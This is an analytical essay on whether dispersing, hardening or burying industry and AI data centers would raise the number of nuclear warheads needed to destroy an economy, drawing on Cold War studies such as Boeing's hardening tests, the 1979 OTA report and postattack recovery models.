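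Voters' main worries about data centers were electricity bills, pollution and local control (Betz 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*; Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Automation doesn't remove these objections and may strengthen them, since a data center brings a town few permanent jobs in return for the power it uses.

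Opposition was already slowing construction before the votes. Quartz (2026) cites an estimate that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets fell from 6,350 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 5,994 a year later, though delays in getting power also contributed.

Local opposition could disperse computing or concentrate it further. Companies might move to less populated areas, where fewer people can object. But every new site needs its own permits, so they might instead expand the campuses they already have.

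### Can distant sites share the work?

The work of running a trained AI model is easy to divide among sites. Each copy needs only a modest group of chips and can answer requests without communicating with the other copies, so a company can spread them over as many sites as it can power. Losing one site reduces capacity but doesn't stop the other sites.

Training a model is harder to divide because the chips have to keep combining their results. Suppose the model takes up 2 terabytes and the link between two sites carries one terabit per second. Sending an update the size of the model then takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, their chips sit idle for 16 of every 26 seconds. Exchanging updates only once every 100 steps cuts the idle time to less than 2 percent, but the two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which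 can make training less effective.

Evidence suggests that this drawback is manageable. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *DiLoCo* (2023) that eight groups of machines could train a small language model just as well while communicating 500 times less often than usual. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that the industry has since focused increasingly on training across several campuses, and describes Google's multi-campus clusters around Omaha and Columbus. The campuses in each cluster are fairly near one another, though probably too far apart for one warhead to destroy them all.

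China has reportedly gone much further. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by Introl, which installs data center equipment, describes a network that opened in December 2025 and connects computing centers in 40 cities. The post repeats a claim that the network is 98 percent as efficient as a single data center, but efficiency depends heavily on which jobs the network runs. The network also spreads computing among cities rather than moving it away from them.

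Companies therefore keep computing in a few places by choice rather than technical necessity. Large sites are cheaper and quicker to run as one system, and no customer pays for computing that could survive a war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists distributed training as one way for the United States to continue developing AI under attack, but judges that computing is currently "very centralized" and fairly easy to destroy.

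### The cost of going underground

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it would be impractical for a state to protect a leading AI project by burying it. The paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard data center and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. It adds that the world's largest supercomputer would be hard to cool underground and hard to enlarge later.

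Construction time would be a serious obstacle even at the low end of the estimate. Companies usually take from just over one year to 3.6 years to build a large AI data center, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). If a surface site takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten. If losses grow in proportion to size and time, the Carnegie Endowment's figure implies that each year of delay would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt site about $5 billion, or $20 billion to $40 billion over the extra four to eight years. At the recent rate of growth, the largest surface sites would become ten times bigger in under three years, so the computer in a government's bunker might be small by the standards of the day when the bunker was finished.

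The cost estimate is harder to assess because Hendrycks and colleagues don't break it down. Epoch puts the cost of Huawei's 170-megawatt site at $6.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, a surface site as large as the one Microsoft plans in Wisconsin would cost about $85 billion. For a buried data center to cost "several hundreds of billions", either burial would have to multiply the total cost several times over, or the facility would have to be much larger than any now under construction. A larger facility seems more likely. Burial can multiply the cost of a building, as it did at Kematen, but much of a data center's cost is its chips, which cost the same wherever they are.

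Existing underground sites are much smaller, and many of them reuse space dug by miners or soldiers. The storage company Iron Mountain runs a data center about 220 feet down in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. The Lefdal data center, in a former Norwegian mine, cools its servers with fjord water, and its operator advertises room for about 200 megawatts, a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity. In Kansas City, companies rent warehouses and light-industrial space in another old limestone mine. domain-b's *Hardened compute* describes fortified data centers as an addition to the ordinary giant campuses, for especially valuable work.

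Heavy equipment can run underground too. Norway has around 200 hydroelectric stations inside rock, with few or no people tending the turbines. But their reservoirs and transmission lines are outside, and most underground data centers also need power from the surface. Daimler-Benz's operations in its gypsum mine similarly depended on the surface in 1945.

Governments could lower the cost by planning for protection from the start. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 proposal for securing American AI development, warns that security "can't be bolted on later" because essential infrastructure takes years to build. The proposal covers theft and sabotage as well as physical attack, but this point applies especially to burial, since a finished campus can't be moved underground.

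### Would a robot economy change the picture?

Some forecasters expect automation to go far beyond the factories of 2026. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described one way this could happen in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. Robots then take over the physical work, until robot factories can build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar argued that such a system might double in size about once a year with existing physical technology and AI that could do all the mental work. They expected much smaller machines to reproduce even faster later.

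If they are right, a robot sector that made 0.1 percent of a country's manufactured goods would match the country's present output after ten doublings, or in a decade at one doubling a year. After three doublings, seven-eighths of its factories would be new, and their owners could have built them almost anywhere. A rule like Truman's, which covered only new plants, could therefore disperse most of a robot economy within a few years.

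The forecast depends on robots being able to produce nearly everything that robots need, including chips, bearings, metals and electricity. If the supply of one input grows more slowly than the rest, the whole system can grow only that fast. Singh's account of maintenance suggests that factories are still far from maintaining themselves, let alone building new factories. Adding power supplies already takes years, and the ballot measures suggest that many communities would resist large numbers of robot factories. A government that considered itself in a race might override those communities, and very capable AI might find ways around some of the technical delays.

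AI computing is a partial test of the forecast of annual doubling, because it has grown even faster than that. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But companies achieved this growth by buying chips, turbines and labor from the rest of the economy, and Epoch reports that spending on this infrastructure doubled to 1.4 percent of US output by early 2026. A sector can grow quickly for a while by taking a larger share of existing resources. Nobody has yet shown that robots can make those resources at the same speed, so the forecast is still conjecture.

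### Three ways to leave the cities

An economy whose production had left the cities could take very different forms, and the differences matter to anyone who threatens it.

In the first case, production is concentrated on a few huge, remote campuses in deserts or farmland, perhaps with their own power stations. An attack on them would kill far fewer people than an attack on a city, but it would need few aimpoints. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites for AI as a form of city avoidance, to keep people away from potential targets.

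Production could instead be spread among hundreds or thousands of ordinary, unhardened buildings far from one another. An attacker would have to aim at many more targets, but almost any warhead that arrived would destroy its target. The attacker could also stop production by cutting the power lines, railways and cables between the sites.

In the last case, production is both dispersed and hardened. Each site is underground or heavily reinforced and has its own power and water supplies. The attacker has to hit many aimpoints with more accurate or more powerful weapons. The owner has to pay for digging and spare equipment, and also loses time.

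The AI data centers now under construction come closest to the first case, though many are not very remote. Manufacturing has moved less, and even Xiaomi's dark factory is on the edge of Beijing. The best-documented move toward dispersed and hardened sites is the United Arab Emirates' plan to split up its giant campus, which came only after the Iranian attacks.

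## How many warheads would dispersed, hardened industry absorb?

An attacker estimating how many warheads it would take to destroy an economy outside the cities needs to know the number of aimpoints and the chance that one warhead will destroy the target at each. Analysts have long used a simple formula for that chance. The number of aimpoints is more uncertain because the defender can spread out its factories, build dummies or protect a few plants with interceptors.

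### One warhead against one site

A warhead's lethal radius against a target is the distance within which its blast destroys that target. The radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so a warhead with eight times the yield reaches only twice as far. Hardening the target shrinks the radius. At high pressures, a site that withstands eight times as much pressure has roughly half the lethal radius.

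Warheads also miss. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads of a given type fall. If *R* is the lethal radius, the kill probability is

*k* = 1 − 0.5^((*R* ÷ CEP)²).

A warhead whose lethal radius equals its CEP has an even chance of destroying the target. The chance is about 0.8 if the lethal radius is one and a half times the CEP, and 0.94 if it is twice the CEP. Some warheads fail before they arrive, so an online calculator from Stevens Institute of Technology includes the weapon's reliability as an input, along with its CEP, its yield and the pressure that destroys the target. If a warhead has a 0.9 chance of arriving in working order, and a 0.9 chance of destroying the target if it does, its overall chance of destroying the target is 0.81.

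Accuracy matters more than yield in this formula, since halving the CEP has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. Hardness has a weaker effect than one might expect. According to *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985), raising a missile silo's hardness from 300 to 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi) only roughly halved an American Minuteman warhead's chance of destroying it, from 97 to 49 percent. At 10,000 psi, the chance was 26 percent.

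Leitenberg adds that the right measure of an arsenal depends on the target. Equivalent megatons suit a city, which is soft and covers a wide area. The number of warheads matters most for an isolated soft target, and kill probability matters most for a hard one. If a country moved its factories from cities into ordinary buildings far apart, the size of an attacker's warheads would therefore matter less and their number would matter more.

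### An invented country with 5,000 sites

Suppose a country has 5,000 industrial sites of equal value, far enough apart that each needs its own aimpoint, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. Destroying half the sites would take about 2,500 ÷ 0.8 = 3,125 warheads. Arranging the same industry differently would change this total greatly.

| Arrangement | Warheads needed to destroy half the industry |
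|---|---|
| 5,000 separate sites | 3,125 |
| 5,000 separate sites, each with a decoy that the attacker cannot tell from the real one | 6,250 |
| 5,000 separate sites, hardened so that the chance of success falls to 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 500 industrial parks of ten sites, each park small enough for one warhead | 313 |

Clustering factories helps an attacker far more than decoys or hardening hinder one. Boeing engineers who studied industrial protection in the 1970s complained that American zoning rules and taxes pushed factories together into industrial parks.

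Destroying more than half the industry becomes harder as the ruins accumulate. In the case without decoys or hardening, 5,000 warheads, one for each site, would destroy about 4,000. An attacker who could see which sites had survived would need about 625 more warheads to bring the damage to 90 percent. An attacker who could not would need 3,125 more instead of 625, because most of them would hit ruins.

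By independent estimates, the United States and Russia each had about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads in 2025, with total stockpiles of roughly 3,700 and 4,300, and China had about 600 warheads in all. If the United States or Russia fired every deployed warhead at the 5,000 separate sites, it would destroy about 27 percent of them. China would destroy fewer than 10 percent. In practice, each country would have lost some warheads and would want others for military targets. But any of the three has enough warheads to destroy half of the 500 parks.

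In McNamara's assured-destruction table, 100 delivered warheads destroy half of Soviet industry. The invented country could absorb 25 times as many hits before losing the same share. AI computing is far more concentrated, and destroying the 86 data centers in Epoch AI's September count would take only about 108 warheads at the same success rate. In any economy, fewer warheads would be needed if the rest of industry depended on a few plants.

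### Packing machines in metal chips

Hardening could matter more if it were cheap and effective. In 1975 Boeing began testing whether it was, following Soviet civil defense manuals. Thomas K. Jones, who had advised the American delegation at arms talks with the Soviet Union, presented the results to Congress in November 1976. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977) reprints the full study.

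Boeing gave the manuals to its facilities manager, Jack Potter, along with a book by the director of a Moscow ball-bearing plant. Potter was to follow the Soviet instructions at the company's machining complex in Auburn, Washington. The team first considered steel canopies that workers could move over the machines. A blast of 20 to 30 psi would overturn a canopy that lacked massive foundations, and about 40 psi was the technical limit.

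The team then turned to the cheapest Soviet method, packing the machines in earth or sandbags. This could protect them up to about 80 psi, beyond which shock moving through the soil would damage even massive equipment. To absorb the shock, the engineers surrounded each machine with crushable material, such as plastic foam or metal chips left over from milling, and put the soil on top. If the soil is deep enough, it forms an arch that carries the load around the machine, as it does over a highway culvert.

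In the first tests, someone drove a pickup truck's wheel onto a buried shoebox, and Potter's team left a grinding machine in the ground for about six weeks to see whether it would rust. In October 1976 the engineers buried equipment near an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Boeing's *Industrial equipment survival/recovery feasibility program during event DICE THROW* concludes that machines buried this way could survive up to 600 psi, whereas typical unprotected machines suffer severe damage at about 10 psi.

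A large grinder survived a blast pressure of 200 psi with a slight dent in its lamp. The crew dug out a small motorbike that had been exposed to 600 psi, cranked it for perhaps five minutes and drove it away. The same pressure destroyed aluminum tubing buried under too little soil for the soil to form an arch over it.

Jones told the committee that protected machines could survive 2,000 feet from a one-megaton explosion. Boeing estimated that preparing all American industry to withstand 200 to 300 psi would cost $2.5 to $3 billion, while preparing it for 40 to 80 psi would cost $200 to $300 million. Jones believed that the Soviet Union already had an effective program of this kind and that it substantially undermined American deterrence.

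The tests are good evidence about blast and shock, but they don't establish that an economy could survive. Crews at Auburn would have needed a few days to bury the vital equipment, which could then produce nothing until it was dug out. Jones expected that much warning because the United States would see the Soviet Union evacuating its cities before an attack. Boeing did not test its largest milling machines in an explosion. It found that fuel stores in the Seattle area stood next to likely targets and would need to be dispersed further or stored underground.

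Boeing's engineers calculated that if 30 percent of the region's machinery still worked, most industries could match their usual output by running three shifts a day. Automated production would remove much of that spare capacity, because a plant that already runs day and night has no idle shifts to use after an attack.

Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the hearing, asked Jones what would happen if attacks continued for weeks or months. He also doubted the price, remarking that when federal programs promise to cost $2 or $3 billion, "you are lucky if it costs 10 times that much."

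### The reply from the Office of Technology Assessment

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, addressed Boeing's claims and concluded that there was "no practicable way to protect an industrial facility" if an enemy aimed a nuclear weapon of 1980s accuracy at it. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had gone further the year before, calling it futile to harden facilities above ground and arguing that even buried ones could not survive if targeted. An attacker could detonate a warhead closer to the ground, which would greatly increase the pressure at the center and only slightly reduce the area of moderate damage.

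Much of this dispute depends on accuracy, as Boeing's assumptions show. Its charts for the Seattle area used a 100-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 1,700 feet to represent the most numerous American weapons and a 1.2-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1,200 feet to represent Soviet ones. If a one-megaton explosion destroys a well-protected machine only within 2,000 feet, as Jones's claim implies, the lethal radius is about 930 feet for the American warhead and 2,130 feet for the Soviet one. The formula gives these chances of destroying a protected machine at the aimpoint.

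| Warhead | CEP (feet) | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 megatons | 1,200 | 0.89 |
| 100 kilotons | 1,700 | 0.19 |
| 100 kilotons | 600 | 0.81 |
| 100 kilotons | 300 | more than 0.99 |

Boeing's method might therefore have worked quite well in Soviet factories against the American warhead Boeing assumed. It would not have saved an American plant from the larger Soviet warhead, and it would have failed in the Soviet Union too if American missiles had been more accurate. Missiles have since become much more accurate. Pimpale cites a 2017 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, and expects that future improvements could reduce the average miss to a few meters. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore has the stronger argument about plants at the aimpoint.

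The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that hardening might still protect machines in plants near a target. Its report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, explains that when several buildings share an aimpoint, hardening all of them forces the attacker to use more or larger warheads, or to accept less damage to the less important buildings. But the office questioned whether anyone could harden entire installations to that extent, and thought owners were more likely to protect a few key machines.

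The two sides also disagreed about what the Soviet Union had built. Jones said that Soviet planners were separating factories by two to five miles. He told the committee that his data came from US intelligence and that officials disagreed about what it meant. The CIA and the Office of Technology Assessment saw little such dispersal, and the CIA concluded in 1978 that Soviet measures could not prevent massive industrial damage.

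Cannell and Schuert (1980) wrote in *Candidate Industrial Preparedness Program*, a later report to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, that the technology for hardening existed "but the money does not." They thought a plant like Boeing's would be fairly easy to prepare, but an electronics company with expensive equipment in light buildings might need major modifications first. Data centers and chip factories are probably more like the electronics company.

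### Deep sites and earth-penetrating weapons

A mine or a tunnel under a mountain offers much more protection than a few feet of soil, and the machines can keep running inside. An attacker might respond with earth-penetrating weapons, which burrow into the ground before exploding so that more of their energy goes into the ground as shock. If burrowing made a warhead as damaging to a tunnel as a surface burst with eight times the yield, its lethal radius against the tunnel would double.

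The National Academies' *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) assumes in its calculations that each weapon reaches its target, gets through any defenses and covering structure, and enters the ground to the required depth. It does not examine how likely any of this is, although it notes that a penetrator has a rougher impact than a weapon that explodes on contact. A planner would have to multiply the kill probability by the chance that all these steps succeed.

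An attacker could stop production at many underground plants without reaching the machines, by blocking entrances, breaking power lines or damaging cooling equipment. Bombing stopped production this way at Daimler-Benz's gypsum mine in 1945. An underground site therefore adds most to the number of warheads an attacker needs if it has its own power, spare parts and several well-separated exits.

Accurate conventional weapons could reduce the number of nuclear warheads an attacker needs. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder 2024) compares ground motion from nuclear surface bursts and conventional earth-penetrating explosions to find how close a conventional weapon must explode to threaten a missile in its silo. Most factories are far softer than silos, so an attacker with enough conventional missiles might use them on remote plants and save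 its nuclear warheads for other targets, though wrecking a large plant could take many conventional missiles.

### Decoys and concealment

A decoy can be much cheaper than a tunnel because it only has to look like a factory. In the invented country, 5,000 perfect decoys add 3,125 warheads to the attacker's bill. Few decoys would be perfect. If the attacker can identify and ignore a fraction *f* of them, it needs

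3,125 × (2 − *f*)

warheads to destroy half the real sites. An attacker who sees through four-fifths of the decoys needs only 3,750.

*Damage Limiting* (1964), a study by the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined a similar problem with missile silos. In one case, the United States had 1,000 missiles and planned to fire half of them at Soviet cities, but Soviet planners could not tell which half. Attacking the silos was never the Soviet Union's best way to protect its cities, because it would waste too many weapons on missiles not aimed at them. It would do better to spend the money on missile defense. Good decoys might similarly persuade an attacker to aim at something other than remote factories.

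A factory is harder to hide than a mobile missile launcher because it stays in one place, where an attacker could watch it for years. Construction crews, new roads and power lines would be visible before production began. Pimpale expects radar satellites to be used to find submarines, and the same satellites could watch the whole world almost continuously, at night and through bad weather. Epoch AI finds large data centers using only public sources, and an intelligence agency would have better tools.

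A decoy would have to withstand the same scrutiny. To imitate a steelworks, a government would need to fake trains, heat and smoke for years. An automated plant would leave less to imitate because it has little commuter traffic. A data center might be the easiest to copy because it ships almost nothing, but a convincing copy would still need a power connection and have to give off a lot of heat. The electricity to produce that heat could cost more than the building. There is very little public evidence on whether dummy factories could fool modern satellites for years, so 6,250 warheads is best read as an upper limit for one decoy per site.

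Swapping real and dummy production might work better. A country with twice as many buildings as it needed could move critical machines among them, so that an attacker's pictures would go out of date. This would suit small robots and machine tools better than blast furnaces, and the attacker might see the moves.

### Defending only some of the plants

Missile defense could also raise the number of warheads an attacker needs, without saving the largest cities. *Damage Limiting* estimated what Nike-X, an antimissile system then under development, would cost the United States. Each defended area would need $400 million of radar and related equipment. Interceptors would cost $1.25 million each and have an 80 percent chance of destroying an incoming object. The analysts assumed that a Soviet missile attacking a defended area would release ten other objects along with its warhead, so the defenders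 would need many interceptors for each missile.

They then calculated what the United States would have to spend to cancel one additional Soviet missile, which they priced at $25 million.

| Share of US industry the defense preserves | Cost of canceling one more Soviet missile | Defender's cost for each dollar the attacker spends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | $3.20 |
| 60% | $140 million | $5.60 |
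| 70% | $260 million | $10.40 |
| 80% | $500 million | $20.00 |

Decoys also reduce the attacker's explosive power, because they take up room on the missile. A follow-up study by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering called this loss "virtual attrition." Even so, the cost-exchange ratio in the earlier analysis favored the attacker at every level of protection, and more strongly at higher levels.

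The attacker usually did best by hitting undefended areas until the next one was worth less than a defended area, after allowing for the missiles lost to its defenses. Under that strategy, spending $17.4 billion to defend 30 areas against missiles and bombers raised the share of industry surviving a 400-missile attack from 37 to 50 percent. An attacker that hit the most valuable areas first would do considerably less damage.

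Dispersal would make this kind of local defense far more expensive. At $400 million each, radar installations for 5,000 separate sites would cost $2 trillion, about three times what the United States produced in 1964. Each installation covered a radius of about ten nautical miles, so one could protect a whole industrial park, and radar for all 500 parks would cost $200 billion. Clustering makes industry cheaper to defend, though also easier to hit. A country with dispersed factories would probably reserve local defenses for the few plants that many others depend on.

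Long-range interceptors could cover many sites without a radar at each one. If the defenders intercepted warheads in midflight, they could use sensors to predict where each would land and stop only those heading for the most important factories. If one warhead were heading for each of 3,125 sites and the defenders could stop 300, they could save the 300 sites they valued most. The attacker would have to send several warheads to any of these sites to be confident of destroying it. The defenders would lose this advantage if every site had the same value, because each interception would then save only one ordinary site.

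Pimpale discusses tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an updated version of a 1980s American plan called Brilliant Pebbles. An interceptor that hit a missile soon after launch could destroy several warheads at once, but the defenders would not yet know which factories those warheads were aimed at.

### Another warhead against another factory

Brodie reckoned that dispersal could not be worth its cost because bombs were so much cheaper than new towns. The costs are closer when the attacker has to buy missiles and the defender pays only the extra cost of building a new factory away from others.

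*Damage Limiting* priced a deployed Soviet missile with a reliability of 0.8 at $20 million in 1964 dollars. If every missile carries one warhead and destroys its target whenever it works, destroying half of the invented country's industry costs an attacker $62.5 billion when the sites are separate and about $6.3 billion when they are in parks. The difference is about $11 million for each site in the country. If separating the factories costs less than that per site, including new roads, power lines and lost efficiency, the defender spends less on separation than it adds to the attacker's costs.

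Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would be somewhat more than $100 million per site. That would add a lot to the cost of a small machine shop, but only about 2 percent to what Epoch AI estimates Huawei's data center near Hohhot cost. Modern missiles can carry several warheads each, and if a missile at the same price carried four, the threshold would fall to about $30 million. These figures are rough, since today's weapons and factories have little in common with those of 1964.

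The Pentagon's calculations for missile silos also suggest that separating targets can raise an opponent's costs. With three Soviet missiles at each aimpoint, the United States had to spend about 90 cents to offset each additional dollar of Soviet spending and preserve 60 percent of U.S. industry. With one missile at each aimpoint, the cost rose to $2. An attacker has less reason to destroy a factory quickly than a missile, but one warhead can wreck several of either if they stand close together.

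Existing arsenals favor the attacker. The United States and Russia have already paid for their warheads, so a rival that began dispersing its industry would have to create many new aimpoints before either needed to buy more. But countries would build factories anyway, so the cost of dispersal is only the extra expense of separating them. Boeing's report conceded that companies in a competitive industry would not spread their most specialized machines among several plants unless regulation made all of them do it. Proxmire suspected that this meant subsidizing uneconomical factories.

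Automation would change the ratio between the cost of missiles and the extra cost of separate sites only if it cut one by a larger proportion than the other. Pimpale expects savings mainly in design, engineering and paperwork, which probably make up a larger share of the cost of a missile than of the cost of tracks, cables and duplicate machinery. On that reasoning, AI that automated office work before it automated construction would help the attacker first.

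Robots that could build factories would shift the advantage toward the defender, especially if new plants could go almost anywhere at little extra cost. The attacker could use similar robots to make missiles, but it would also need nuclear material for every new warhead, and a treaty might limit how many it could deploy. A country with a large lead in automation could add factories faster than a poorer rival could add warheads. If the two countries were equally automated, the outcome would depend on costs that nobody can yet estimate, and on whether the defender's companies kept building next to one another because those sites were cheapest.

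## Could an automated economy rebuild after a nuclear attack?

A government that could replace a factory within a year would be less afraid of losing it. The RAND strategist Herman Kahn listed long-term recuperation among the risks that leaders might weigh when deciding whether to go to war (*The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, 1960). RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) had already suggested that a country able to protect its people and economy might have more freedom of action in peacetime.

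In *On Thermonuclear War*, also from 1960, Kahn divided the United States into an imaginary "A country", made up of the 50 to 100 largest metropolitan areas, and a "B country", made up of the remaining small cities, towns and farmland. He argued that the A country could not survive without the B country, but that the B country could survive alone and had the resources and skills to rebuild the A country in about ten years. The Soviet Union offered a precedent. According to Kahn's figures, which Wohlstetter (2010) gives in *Herman Kahn*, Germany occupied territory with 40 percent of the Soviet population and industry, and the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth, yet it rebuilt in six years.

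Kahn acknowledged that he was optimistic in assuming that the fighting would be over, that survivors would get through the first emergency and go back to work, and that somebody would clear any bottlenecks. His estimate of the recovery time rose with the number of deaths, from ten years after 20 million deaths to fifty years after 80 million.

The argument also required the B country to escape largely unharmed, which was plausible when it contained few targets worth a warhead. Automated production would put much more industry there, making the B country better able to rebuild the cities but giving an enemy more reason to attack it. The B country would also have to look after refugees. *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes undamaged Soviet areas taking in evacuees and sending out rescue teams while trying to produce as much as possible. A remote plant run by robots would have little housing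 for evacuees.

### Two kinds of economic model

In 1973 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) used an input-output model to estimate for the US Army how long the American economy would take to recover from a nuclear attack. Such a model lists how much each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its product, so an analyst can work out what mix of goods the surviving factories could make if a government reassigned them. *Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987), a critical study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that SRI's model had 15 sectors and assumed that every $2 of new capital would add $1 to annual output. SRI simulated attacks of 250 to 1,250 megatons, aimed to do the most economic damage. In the simulations, the economy recovered completely within about 15 years whatever the size of the attack.

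A 1974 study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used input-output analysis to calculate that a 10 percent cut in the capacity of iron and steel foundries would leave final demand, meaning the goods that consumers, investors and governments want, more than 40 percent short. But if a planner cut every industry by 10 percent, the remaining steel would be enough for all of them, and the country would lose only a tenth of its output. The larger figure presumably describes a shortage that falls unevenly. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how well planners manage the surviving capacity.

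The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) commissioned a different kind of model, which consultants completed in 1980. It linked 14 sectors through hundreds of equations and simulated the economy in three-week steps for about two decades after an attack. The model did not require supply to match demand, so a shortage in one sector could spread to others and then worsen the original one. Sastry and colleagues modified the model to represent liquid fuels separately and used it to look for the smallest attack that would collapse the American economy.

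Sastry and colleagues modeled an attack with 239 weapons on refineries, ports, pipeline junctions and the national oil reserve. The weapons had yields of 200 or 550 kilotons and made up less than 2 percent of the Soviet arsenal, measured in equivalent megatons. The researchers compared the results with those of two other attacks, one that destroyed 40 percent of everything evenly and a larger one that added 92 weapons against producers of metals, chips, bearings, engines and generators.

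| Simulated attack | Manufacturing capacity destroyed at once | What happens to output |
|---|---|---|
| Even destruction of every sector | 40% | Returns to its prewar level in about 25 years |
| 239 weapons on fuel | 8% | Falls by more than half in the first year |
| 239 weapons on fuel, with a mild loss of morale | 8% | Stays at about a quarter of its prewar level for 20 years |
| 239 weapons on fuel, with a moderate loss of morale | 8% | Collapses within three years |
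| 331 weapons on fuel and key industries | 16% | Resembles the attack on fuel, with more instability at first |

The attack on fuel killed about 8 percent of the population directly, but almost 60 percent were dead within two years, mainly because trucks and trains could not carry food from the farms to the coasts. Doubling food imports raised output by about 15 percent, and doubling other imports too added little more.

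Sastry and colleagues at MIT accused SRI of designing its model so that the economy would recover. SRI had conceded that steady growth after the first two years was "built into the models", that its results were upper limits, and that it could not represent transport bottlenecks. It justified the steady growth by assuming that firm government control would suppress disruption. But the MIT group also set some important inputs by hand, including repair times.

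The two groups' simulated refinery attacks show that they disagreed mainly about whether a shortage does lasting harm. When SRI simulated 250 megatons on refineries, output fell to 22 percent of its prewar level in the second year, then rose to 61 percent in the third and 94 percent in the fifth. Output jumped in the third year because SRI assumed that replacing the lost plants would take two years, and in its model a shortage did little lasting harm once the plants were back. In the MIT group's standard case, transport recovered almost as quickly, regaining about half its capacity within two years and nearly all of it in about three. But by then people had starved and factories had used up their stocks, so the economy could not simply resume.

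No one has tested either prediction. The MIT group left out fallout and assumed that scarce goods would go where they were most useful, so the real outcome might be worse than its simulations. But it also said that people might move to the farmland and avoid mass starvation, although output would then settle at a lower level. The group trusted its model for general trends but not exact quantities. The death toll is therefore much less certain than the finding that a small, selective attack can do more lasting harm than a larger, even one.

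Both models also start with working institutions. In *Emergency Mobilization for Postattack Reorganization*, Brown (1968) complained that recovery studies usually assumed an intact government, stable money and available credit before looking at shortages. For *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979) reviewed the American research and consulted more than forty experts. They found no single factor that would rule out recovery and no way to prove that it would happen. They saw human behavior and management, more than physical resources, as the main unknowns.

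### An attack on refineries

*The Effects of Nuclear War* examined a smaller attack, in which each superpower fired only ten missiles at the other's oil industry. The American missiles would have destroyed 73 percent of Soviet refining capacity and left almost everything else standing.

The armed forces would have first claim on the remaining fuel. Before the attack, farms had used a third of the country's gasoline and diesel, which was more than the refineries could now produce in total. *The Effects of Nuclear War* expected the government to slaughter livestock, send factory workers into the fields and bring old steam locomotives out of storage. No warhead would hit the giant truck complex on the Kama River, but it would stand idle because there was no fuel for the trucks the country already had. The economy would survive, but the attack would set it back by many years.

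The matching Soviet attack left the United States with about a third of its refining capacity and few ports that could handle oil. Running the surviving refineries harder would raise their output by only 4 percent, because they already run day and night. Rationing could keep farms, railroads and police supplied, but many businesses that depended on cars would close, and new refineries would take years to build.

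These outcomes are much milder than the MIT group's, partly because the attacks left more fuel. A country with a third of its refineries can keep its most important services running. With less than 5 percent and no ports, it may be unable to collect even its stored fuel, because pumping and hauling it takes fuel. Sastry and colleagues called this a minimum energy threshold. They estimated that switching to other fuels could replace only about 4 percent of American oil use. Germany's wartime fuel shortage likewise stopped tanks and aircraft that its factories had built.

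An automated economy with electric trucks and robots might not need much oil. It would then depend more heavily on the power grid.

### What machines would make easier

Automation could remove several of the obstacles to rebuilding described in these studies. Sastry and colleagues expected an attack on cities to kill many engineers and destroy the records of the plants they ran. But software and designs are easy to copy, so one surviving archive could preserve much of an industry's knowledge. The software would still need computers to run on, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf found in 2026.

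Robots don't need food or housing, and they don't get discouraged. In the FEMA model, hunger helped turn a fuel shortage into a long depression, and a loss of public confidence made it worse. If confidence fell to a quarter of its normal level, between a quarter and half of the workforce stopped taking part. When the MIT group changed half the deaths in its even attack to injuries, first-year output was about a third lower, because injured people needed food and care and could not work. Factories without workers would avoid much of this loss, but the country would still have injured and hungry people in its cities, and its government would have to decide how much of the surviving power and transport to use for them.

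Greene and colleagues thought learning to live with radiation would be one of the hardest parts of recovery. Most electronics can withstand many times the radiation dose that would kill a person, so robots could clear rubble and restart plants sooner than human crews.

Automation might also make recovery easier to manage. *The Effects of Nuclear War* doubted that a postwar American government could survey what had survived nationwide, because people would fear that any stocks they reported would be confiscated. Workers might refuse to leave home without protection from looters and a currency they trusted. Networked factories could report their own damage, and robots would work without wages. But someone would still need the authority to direct the factories and robots, and the owners of a damaged power station and a surviving factory might disagree about whose repairs came first.

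### Chips, power and electromagnetic pulse

Robots that build other robots need chips, and chip plants are among the hardest factories to replace. They require extremely pure materials and specialized machines, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In 1987 Sastry and colleagues found 80 percent of American semiconductor capacity in 39 areas, each small enough to target with one weapon. Ball and roller bearings, which robots also need, were even more concentrated, with 80 percent of capacity in 29 areas. Those figures are out of date, but the most advanced chipmaking is now heavily concentrated in Taiwan. A country that depends on Taiwan's plants could lose its supply without being attacked itself.

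Large power transformers are another likely bottleneck. Manufacturers build them to order, and utilities often wait years for one even in peacetime. Many robot motors contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, most of which China refines. A factory controlled from a distant data center also stops when the link fails, unless it can run on its own.

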